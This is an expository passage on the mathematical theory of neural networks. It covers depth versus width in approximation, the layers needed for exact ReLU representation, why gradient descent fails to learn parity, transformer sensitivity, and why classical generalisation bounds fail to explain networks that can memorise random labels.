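Barron's networks have a single hidden layer. To see what more layers add, take the *tent map*, which Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used to compare deep and shallow networks. For inputs between 0 and 1, it takes two ReLUs:

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

The graph of T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the output is fed into a second copy of the map. T(x) goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and back from 1 to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The second copy traces a complete tent each time, so the result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces with 512 peaks. The network has ten hidden layers of two units each, or 20 units in total.

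The graph of a network with one input and one hidden layer can bend only once per unit. A graph with 1,024 pieces bends 1,023 times, so the network needs at least 1,023 units to produce it. With 20 copies of the map, the deep network uses 40 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs more than a million.

Telgarsky traced the difference to how the number of pieces grows when functions are combined. Adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, while feeding one into the other can give as many as k·l. Widening a layer adds more functions to the sum, while adding a layer feeds those sums into new functions, so a ReLU network with one input and L hidden layers of m units has at most (2m)ᴸ pieces.

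The shallow network cannot closely approximate the 20-unit network either. At the 1,024 points i/1024, for i from 0 to 1,023, the 20-unit network outputs exactly 0 when i is even and 1 when i is odd. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, and Telgarsky's bound implies that it gets the parity of i wrong at 20% or more of the points. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the argument to any depth. It showed that for every k there is a network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64.

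These theorems measure a network's size by its number of units, and the results change if the measure depends on the size of the weights. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) required the absolute values of the weights entering each unit after the first layer to add up to no more than 1, and also limited the output weights. Under these limits, depth enlarges the set of functions that ReLU networks with one input can compute by no more than a fixed factor, however many layers there are. The tent network exceeds the limit, because the absolute values of the weights entering each later unit add up to at least 6. Its advantage from depth comes from repeated stretching, which produces slopes of 1,024 after ten layers. Nakhleh and Nowak also argue that the number of units in an overparameterised network may reveal little about which functions learning favours.

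### Squares, spheres and other targets

A sawtooth is an odd thing to want from a network, but sawtooths are also useful parts. Yarotsky's rates depend on this. Write T_s for s copies of the tent map in a row. Then

$$x^2 \approx x - \frac{T_1(x)}{4} - \frac{T_2(x)}{16} - \cdots - \frac{T_m(x)}{4^m}$$

with an error of at most 4^(−(m+1)) for x between 0 and 1. At x = ½, for instance, the first correction is ¼ and all the later ones are zero, which gives exactly ¼. Ten terms bring the error below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) builds this network with layers of at most five units, so ten layers take no more than 50. A single hidden layer needs at least 724 units for the same accuracy, because a straight piece of length h misses x² by at least h²/8 somewhere.

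Adding and subtracting squares gives products, as in the Kolmogorov–Arnold example, and products give the polynomials on Yarotsky's patches. Yarotsky also proved that a ReLU network with a fixed number H of hidden layers needs at least c·ε^(−1/(2H)) units to approximate any twice continuously differentiable function that isn't affine to within ε. For x², the number of units grows only like ln(1/ε) if depth can grow too.

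With many inputs, adding a second hidden layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, constructed a function that a small network with two hidden layers can express, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate beyond a certain constant accuracy unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs. The function is approximately *radial*, which means it depends only on the input's distance from the origin. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the first of two hidden layers can square each input and the next weighted sum gives the squared distance, so the second layer only has to approximate a function of one number. A network with one hidden layer has to approximate a function that varies in every direction using units that each vary in only one.

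Proving that depth matters is harder for functions that are not built to show it. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently and whose slope grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. Proving that polynomial-size networks of some fixed depth, six or more, cannot approximate one of these functions would also require proving new limits on *threshold circuits*, a simple model of computation. The *natural-proofs barrier*, a theorem about why certain kinds of argument fail, is an obstacle to proving such limits. The shortage of realistic examples may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs, and it is not good evidence that depth is unimportant.

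### Functions built from small parts

Networks can also escape the curse if the target function has a structure that they can copy. Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them two at a time:

$$f = h_7\Big(h_5\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\; h_6\big(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big)$$

If all seven parts have outputs between 0 and 1 and obey the slope limit from the start of this section, an error in a part's inputs passes through without growing, and each of the three levels adds its own error. If every part is accurate to 1/30, the total error is at most 0.1. A table for one part has 30 × 30 = 900 cells, so all seven together have 6,300. A direct table for all eight inputs has 10⁸ cells. With 1,024 inputs, there are ten levels and 1,023 parts, and the tables for the parts have about 10⁷ cells in total, compared with 10¹⁰²⁴ for a direct table.

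Tomaso Poggio and his colleagues made this the basis of a general theory. In *Position* (2025), a deep network that mirrors the structure of a function with d inputs needs on the order of d·ε⁻² parameters. The corresponding bound for one hidden layer is ε^(−d). The exponent for the deep network depends on the number of inputs to each part of the function, and d enters only as a multiplier. Their earlier review, *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), suggests that assumptions about this kind of structure may be at least as effective as smoothness.

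The main argument that real tasks have this form is about computation. A program that runs in a reasonable time is a sequence of simple steps, each reading only a few values. *Position* concludes that every efficiently computable function has such a structure, and that a deep network of polynomial size can approximate it. Recognising frogs is one of these functions if some program can do it efficiently.

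The argument is too general to explain much by itself. It doesn't guarantee that the steps are few or that the parts keep errors small. Ten tent maps applied in a row are a composition of simple parts, but they can multiply a small error in the input by 1,024. The success of convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of the layer below, fits the theory better. But these networks also reuse weights at every position in the image, which helps for other reasons. A direct test would require identifying the parts of a real task and checking whether each has few inputs and a moderate slope.

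### How many layers does exact representation need?

One hidden layer is enough for approximation, but exact representation needs at least two. For example, the graph of the maximum of three numbers has a fold where x₁ = x₂, but only where both are larger than x₃, so the fold stops partway. A unit in a single hidden layer folds the graph along an entire flat surface, and adding such folds together cannot produce one that stops partway.

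A network can find the maximum of several numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on, with one hidden layer per round. Since every continuous piecewise linear function can be built from maxima, ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough for any such function of n inputs (the brackets mean rounding up). Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that some of these functions need that many.

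Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture. They found the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where a tournament takes three. Their formula is half of a sum of nine terms, five with a plus sign and four with a minus sign, and each term is a maximum that two layers can compute. For the numbers 5, 1, 2, 3 and 0, it gives

$$\tfrac12\,(10 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 6 - 7 - 8 - 6 - 6) = 5$$

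The first term is twice the largest number, and the others cancel. A tournament can't use this trick because it never subtracts one maximum from another. Bakaev and colleagues extended the trick to show that ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough for n ≥ 3 inputs. For 3,072 inputs, that reduces the number of hidden layers from 12 to 9.

In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved that two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, for any number of inputs. They gave two proofs, both developed with substantial help from AI models, and Claude Opus 5.5 translated one of them into the proof-checking language Lean. The weights must include fractions, because an earlier theorem shows that with only whole-number weights, computing the maximum of n numbers requires ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers.

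Two hidden layers are enough, but they may have to be very wide. Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) simplified the construction for the maximum and gave exact widths. For three numbers, the layers have 7 and 5 units. For ten numbers, his formula gives 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while a tournament of pairwise comparisons uses about 30 units in four layers. Narrower two-layer networks may exist, and approximating the maximum takes far fewer units. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) cites a 2024 result that two hidden layers can approximate the maximum of n numbers with a number of units proportional to n².

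## Does training find the functions a network can represent?

Training can fail to find a function even when the network has parameters that compute it exactly. Networks of polynomial size can represent whatever a program can compute efficiently, but finding the parameters with the lowest training error is NP-hard, as Abbe and Sandon recall in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). So no efficient method can find them in every case unless P equals NP.

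Worst cases say little about ordinary tasks, and networks often train well. Parity is more instructive, because it is a simple function that gradient descent handles badly. Choose k of the d bits in a string, and let s be the number of ones among them. The target is 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. One hidden layer of k ReLUs computes it exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \cdots \pm 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k+1)$$

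The graph zigzags between 0 and 1. For s = 3 and k = 4, the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1.

Finding which bits matter is also easy with the right algorithm. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, with one unknown per bit. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with about 99.9% probability, and Gaussian elimination then solves the equations almost instantly.

Gradient descent can fail to find a function that the network can represent. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to tell whether a random subset of its d input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, more than enough to represent any such parity function. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits, accuracy did not rise above chance in a reasonable time.

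### Why the gradient says so little

The reason is that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target. Write the target h(x) as +1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. With the squared loss ½(p − h)², the slope of the average loss for one parameter is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p\,g\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h\,g\,]$$

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter, and 𝔼 is the average over all inputs. The first term does not involve the target. Everything the slope reveals about h is in the second term, which measures how strongly g correlates with h.

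Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the correlation between them is zero. The 2ᵈ possible parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to 𝔼[g²], which leaves an average of 𝔼[g²]/2ᵈ for each. Adding up the parameters gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

$$\text{average over } h \text{ of } \big\|\nabla F_h - \overline{\nabla F}\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

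Here F_h is the loss for target h, the bar marks the average gradient over all targets, and G² is an upper limit on the sum of 𝔼[g²] over all parameters. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than about G/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of roughly G/√B. The target-dependent part can therefore be distinguished from this error only if each batch has around a billion examples.

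The bound holds for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not help. Finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve accuracy either. A network that computes the parity of 14 of the 15 relevant bits is right exactly half the time, the same as random guessing.

The theorem applies when the subset is unknown. If the subset is known in advance, a designer can choose a network that suits it. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

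Nearly equal gradients are not enough to prove that training fails. The formal proof also assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with some arbitrary error, which may be much smaller than a computer's rounding error. Under that assumption, the algorithm needs exponentially many steps. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) pointed out that the assumption matters, because the gradients for individual random inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the parity.

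### A network built to learn

Abbe and Sandon turned that observation into a theorem. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the number of bits), their method builds a network that learns the same class, with almost the same accuracy, by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Building the network takes polynomial time and does not require knowing the target function, but the starting weights are far from random. The gradient from a single example depends on that example's input and label, so updates can store information about the example in the weights. The network is designed so that each update carries out part of the algorithm, which for parity could be elimination. The result holds even with moderate noise in the gradients.

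Averaging gradients over many examples removes this possibility. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with large enough batches and a little noise cannot learn random parities in polynomial time from any starting weights. Their proof uses *cross-predictability*, which measures how well one randomly chosen function from the class predicts another. For parities of k out of n bits, it is about 1 divided by the number of possible subsets, which is 1/161,700 for 3 bits out of 100 and about 10⁻²⁹ for 50 out of 100. Gradient descent of this kind can learn such parities efficiently only if k stays fixed as n grows.

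The positive theorem means that any proof that gradient descent cannot learn parity has to assume something about the starting weights, the batch size or the noise. The theorem relies on a designer who in effect writes a learning algorithm into the starting weights. Nobody trains networks like this, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm this way.

### When the examples are not enough

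In the parity problem, a few dozen examples contain the answer, and the difficulty is in extracting it. For other functions that small networks can represent, the examples themselves are the bottleneck. Take ten inputs between 0 and 1 and the function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - 20\,(|x_1 - c_1| + \cdots + |x_{10} - c_{10}|)\big)$$

This is a spike of height 1 at the point c, and zero outside a cube with sides of 0.1. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has only 21 units. The region has room for 10¹⁰ separate cubes of this size, and a million examples can fall into at most a million of them. For at least 99.99% of the places where the spike could be, every example has the value 0. No algorithm can then distinguish the spike from the function that is zero everywhere, so its approximation of one of them must be wrong by at least 1/2 at c.

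Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved a limit on every algorithm, randomised or not, that uses only a function's values at individual points. Stochastic gradient descent is one of these algorithms. None of them can match the accuracy that approximation theorems guarantee for the best network of a given size across the whole of certain classes of functions that networks approximate well. A better optimiser would not remove this limit, since it would still learn only from examples.

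The theorem gives a guarantee about a whole class of functions, and the hardest functions in that class may look nothing like real tasks. In the example, missing the spike hardly affects the average error. But the theorem does mean that rates such as Yarotsky's, which describe the best possible network, do not predict what training will achieve with a given number of examples.

### What random networks compute

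Ordinary training starts from random weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that it fails whenever the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute. If they are right, those functions limit what training can learn.

Early evidence came from counting linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a ReLU network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Doubling the number of units in a random network roughly doubles this average, whereas adding just two units to the tent-map network doubles its number of regions.

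*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that the number of regions changed little during training and stayed far below the maximum, even on tasks where more regions would have helped. This agrees with Ba and Caruana's earlier observation that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones. More recent work, such as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), studies how densely the regions are packed near the data, which matters more for a network's predictions than their total number across all possible inputs. These results suggest that the exponential advantage of depth depends on carefully chosen weights, which random initialisation is unlikely to produce.

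For functions of bits, a more useful measure is *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length N. Flipping any single bit changes a string's parity, so parity has sensitivity N on every string, the largest value possible.

Majority, which tests whether more than half the bits are ones, is much less sensitive. With five bits, flipping one bit can change the answer only if the string has two or three ones. There are 20 such strings, each with sensitivity 3, and the other 12 have sensitivity 0, so the average is 60/32, or about 1.9. With 101 bits, about 16% of strings have sensitivity 51 and the rest have 0, for an average of about 8. For N bits, the average grows like √N.

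### Why random transformers miss parity

A transformer can compute parity for strings of every length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer is too few, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only slightly faster than √N. Earlier constructions used two layers but relied on unusual design choices. The paper gives a four-layer construction that uses standard softmax attention.

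Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of the parameter space such solutions take up. Suppose a transformer has L layers and represents each position by D numbers. Draw its parameters at random, either uniformly from a bounded region or from certain Gaussian distributions, and keep them fixed while the strings get longer. The output must be above a fixed margin ξ to count as a yes, and below −ξ to count as a no. Then with probability 1, for every sufficiently large N, the transformer has at least

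$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0. Parity has none. The parameter settings that compute it on arbitrarily long strings therefore have a total volume of zero, and a random draw almost surely misses them.

The proof follows the effect of flipping one bit. Attention averages over all N positions, so the flip changes the average by only about 1/N. Later layers could magnify the change through *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A standard deviation close to zero would make a small change large, but this happens only in a tiny part of the parameter space. Elsewhere, the effect of a flip shrinks below the margin as N grows, and the network's answer stays the same.

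In practice, programmers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The theorem assumes this constant is zero, which makes the transformer more powerful. Kövér and colleagues proved that when the constant is positive, no parameter setting computes any non-constant function on arbitrarily long strings with a fixed margin. This does not contradict the four-layer construction, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues accept the most likely answer however small its margin.

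The theorem leaves a lot open about training. It applies only when the string length N is "sufficiently large", and that threshold can be high. For a transformer with four layers and a width of 256, the formula gives about N²⁶·⁹ strings of sensitivity 0, which is more than the total number of strings, 2ᴺ, until N passes 200. The full bound therefore cannot hold for strings shorter than that, but transformers already fail on much shorter ones.

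It also rules out functions that transformers do learn, such as FIRST, which returns the first bit and so has sensitivity 1 on every string. All the models that Kövér and colleagues trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. The theorem does not rule out majority, because majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0. Their models learned majority too, but Kövér and colleagues only conjecture that its solutions have positive volume.

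The largest gap is that the theorem describes random parameters, and training moves them. Gradient descent can in principle end up in a region of zero volume. Kövér and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to, because training resembles Bayesian updating, which never assigns probability to something that had none at the start. They acknowledge that the resemblance is not exact. (Parameter volume also appears in explanations of why networks generalise.)

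Their experiments are more direct evidence of a bias at practical lengths. In randomly initialised transformers, the great majority of 100-bit strings had a sensitivity at or near 0. A function that assigns its answers by coin tosses would have an average sensitivity of 50.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares how well seven theories predict what transformers learn on 19 tasks. Besides parity and majority, the tasks include looking up a symbol by its position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in a graph. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard for transformers. Where no one had worked out a theory's prediction for a task, Altabaa and colleagues proved it.

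The main experiment used a transformer with four layers, a width of 256, four attention heads and rotary positional encoding, a common way to represent each token's position. It covered inputs of 8 to 256 items and training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five runs of each combination. A task counted as easy if at least one run on inputs of 256 items scored 90% or more, on a scale where guessing scores 0%.

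A second experiment tested *length generalisation*, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. The networks were trained on inputs of size up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. A third experiment gave the tasks to five existing language models. The table shows how many predictions were correct, with the results of a simple rule in the last row for comparison.

| Theory | How it describes transformers | Same length | Longer inputs | Language models |
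|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head reads one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, plus gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions with some property | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
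| MPC | Many machines with little memory that exchange messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Limited information flow from earlier to later parts of the input | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Difficulty of learning depends on average sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Call every task hard | None | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best of the six theories that cover every task, but on the language models, no theory did better than predicting that every task is hard. In the main experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard.

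The rest has to do with what "easy" means. In some theories, it means that someone can write down suitable parameters, which does not guarantee that training will find them. In others, such as TC⁰, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out. TC⁰ and MPC each classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy.

The wrong predictions often point to something a theory leaves out. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO assume that attention can pick out only a fixed number of positions, so they classify majority as hard. But real attention can average over the whole input, and the transformers learned majority and applied it to longer strings. C-RASP can count but cannot search for a position by its content, so it wrongly predicts that transformers will struggle to find the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and report what came next.

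A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Four theories predict that parity is hard for transformers, three of them because their model of a transformer cannot compute it. But a transformer can easily represent parity for eight-bit strings, the shortest in the experiment. Attention averages the bits, and a few hidden units compute a zigzag function of that average. The task doesn't require generalisation either, because there are only 256 such strings and a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. Yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs.

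Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is optimisation, and they suspect that sensitivity theory, which Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed in 2024, comes closest to the real cause. According to this theory, the good parameter settings for a highly sensitive function are isolated, so a small step away from one ruins the result. The argument about random subsets doesn't apply here, because the target is always the parity of all the bits. But each run had only 2,048 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show that longer training would fail.

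The same transformers did sometimes learn the parity of two or three fixed positions in a longer string, as one would expect from the results on small k. But at each size of 64 and above, at most one of 25 runs succeeded.

Length generalisation depended heavily on the positional encoding. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine encodings with three sizes of network, making 27 combinations. Five of these combinations worked for the symbol-search task. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only one run of one combination succeeded, and that combination used no positional encoding. No encoding worked for every task, and none of the seven theories explains which encoding a task needs.

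### Teaching the intermediate steps

Some failures disappear when the training data include more than the final answer. In one of the graph tasks, the network reads a list of links and must determine whether a particular link is on it. The small transformers failed when trained only on the correct final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues labelled every link in the list according to whether it was the right one, the transformers learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run narrowly missed the threshold. The same kind of network can therefore both represent and learn the solution. However, the new version also put the question before the list instead of after it, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

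Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar effect in images. Each example consisted of k small pictures of a straight line, and the target was the parity of the number of lines that sloped a certain way. They trained one network for 20,000 steps on the final answer alone, and another for only 2,500 steps on both the final answer and the direction of each line's slope. The second network did far better, and the gap grew quickly with k until the first made no progress. With only the final answer, the part of the network that processes the pictures gets almost no useful signal, for the same reason that the gradient contains so little information about a parity.

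A language model can also work in steps, by writing intermediate results and reading them back. The seven theories describe only a single pass through the network, so Altabaa and colleagues turned off this reasoning for their main comparison. The five language models they tested date from July 2024 to March 2026. Without reasoning, the models reliably solved only two kinds of task up to size 128: checking whether every bit in a string is 1, and the link task that the small transformers had failed. They failed on majority and on looking up symbols by position, both of which the small transformers had learned. Pretraining on large amounts of text evidently changes which tasks are easy, and theories of the architecture alone do not capture that.

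With reasoning turned on, GPT-5, one of the five models, solved most of the tasks at size 128, including parity. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one version of the lookup task. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers with intermediate steps can provably compute more than those without. Transformers can already represent parity in a single pass, so intermediate steps probably help with this task by making each step simple. To extend a running parity by one bit, a model needs only the previous result and the next bit, however long the string is.

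## If a network can memorise random labels, why trust it on new data?

A function that fits every training example can still be wrong on new ones. A *generalisation bound* is a proved upper limit on the gap between a function's error on training data and its error on new data from the same source. The simplest bound covers a finite set of functions H, and its proof takes two steps.

If someone picks a single function before seeing any data, its training error on n examples behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples, there is a 95% probability that the true error is at most 0.6 percentage points above the training error.

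Training, however, picks the function after seeing the data, so it may pick one that was merely lucky. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, the chance that someone gets all ten right is about 63%, though nobody has any skill. To allow for luck, add up the failure probabilities of all the functions in H. The total is at most |H|·e^(−2nt²), where |H| is the number of functions. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

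$$\text{error on new data} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million 32-bit parameters can compute at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 functions, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is about 15. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this limit is useless, or *vacuous*. It would take about 11 million examples to bring the limit below 1, and 1.1 billion to bring it down to 0.1.

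In practice, people trust a network because its test error is low. The parameters are fixed before testing begins, so the network counts as a single function and ln|H| is 0. With 10,000 test images, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, again with 95% probability. That is a good reason to trust the network on new data from the same source, but it doesn't explain why the network works. Theorists hoped that bounds computed from the training data would explain that.

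Counting functions is crude because many are nearly the same. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest collection of points that a set of functions can divide into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, since lines can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points. If the VC dimension is d, the gap is at most of the order of √(d ln n / n). As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), such a guarantee holds for every possible data source if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

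The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. The family of classifiers that output 1 when sin(αx) is positive has one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. Dziugaite and Roy note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of parameters. Generalization bounds based on VC dimension are therefore vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples.

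### Training on random labels

These bounds hold for every function in a set at once, a property called *uniform convergence*. They could still explain generalisation if training only reached a small part of the set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced each training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one of the ten classes, then trained standard networks with the settings used for the true labels. Nothing about an image predicts a random label, so a network can fit the random labels only by memorising them.

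| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy with regularisation | True labels: test accuracy without | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
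| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

*Regularisation* means anything added to training to prevent overfitting. Here it was weight decay, which penalises large weights, plus random cropping of the images for Inception and AlexNet. The random-label runs used neither. All four networks memorised nearly all 50,000 labels, and on the test images they did no better than guessing, which scores 10%.

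The results on ImageNet were similar. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels from 1,000 classes, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the 0.1% expected from guessing. With the true labels, it reached 77.8% on the test images with three kinds of regularisation and 59.8% with none. Regularisation helped a lot, but the network generalised far better than chance even without it.

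Training on random labels took longer than ordinary training by only a small factor. The networks could also fit images made of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random. A network can evidently learn a pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

A small network can represent a function that fits random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights. Their construction uses a weighted sum to map each image to a different point on a line. One ReLU per point is then enough to fit the labels, much as in the proof of universal approximation for one input.

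### What the experiment refutes

The classical explanation of generalisation combines several claims, and the experiment affects them differently.

| Claim | After the experiment |
|---|---|
| If a set of functions is small enough for the number of examples, training error is close to true error for all of them. | Still true, because it is a theorem. |
| The set of functions that training can reach is small enough. | False for these networks, because it includes functions that fit random labels. |
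| Regularisation makes the set small enough. | False in most of the cases tested. Inception still fitted random labels with weight decay, but the small AlexNet did not. |
| Training on a set that is too large leads to overfitting. | False as a general rule, because the same networks generalise when the labels are true. It was never a theorem. |

The experiment also rules out any bound that ignores the labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm, the images and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the training error is about 0 and the test error about 0.9, so such a bound must be at least about 0.9 in both cases to be correct. Zhang and colleagues made this point about *uniform stability*, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a trained network's loss, whatever the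 labels are.

But a bound may still depend on the function that training finds. The experiment shows that a network can memorise random labels, but the network may not be memorising when it trains on true ones. Perhaps training on true labels finds functions from a much smaller set, for which uniform convergence works.

### When a smaller set does not help

Many researchers followed this idea and derived bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse as the amount of data grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the right digit scored at least 10 higher than every other digit on 99% of the training images. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43),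 but two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weights grew with n. They trained these networks on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Better measures of weight size might have solved this problem, so Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no choice of a smaller set helps. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which depend only on its class, and D noise coordinates, which are random and centred on zero. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each of n training examples. The label y is +1 or −1, so the classifier is right when y times its output is positive. This product is the sum of a signal part and a noise part.

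With the scales in their example, the signal part is always 4. The noise weights are the sum of the noise vectors from training, each multiplied by its label. For a training example, this sum includes the example's own noise, so the noise part is about 32 and the total about 36. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the weights, so if D is 1,000 times n, the noise part is typically only about 1 in either direction. The total then stays close to 4, and the classifier is almost always right.

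If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the noise part becomes about −32, the total becomes about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

Uniform convergence therefore fails even for the smallest useful set of classifiers, which contains only those that training produces from typical data sets. All of them have a true error close to 0. A uniform bound may leave out a small share δ of the possible data sets, but it must leave out the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, the remaining data sets must include some typical data set together with its reversed version. The classifier trained on the original is wrong on every example in the reversed version, so the bound cannot be much below 1.

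A ReLU network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives a data set as probable as the original. The network got all these points wrong, because its boundary between the classes bulged around each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn functions that are simple overall but have many tiny irregularities near the training data.

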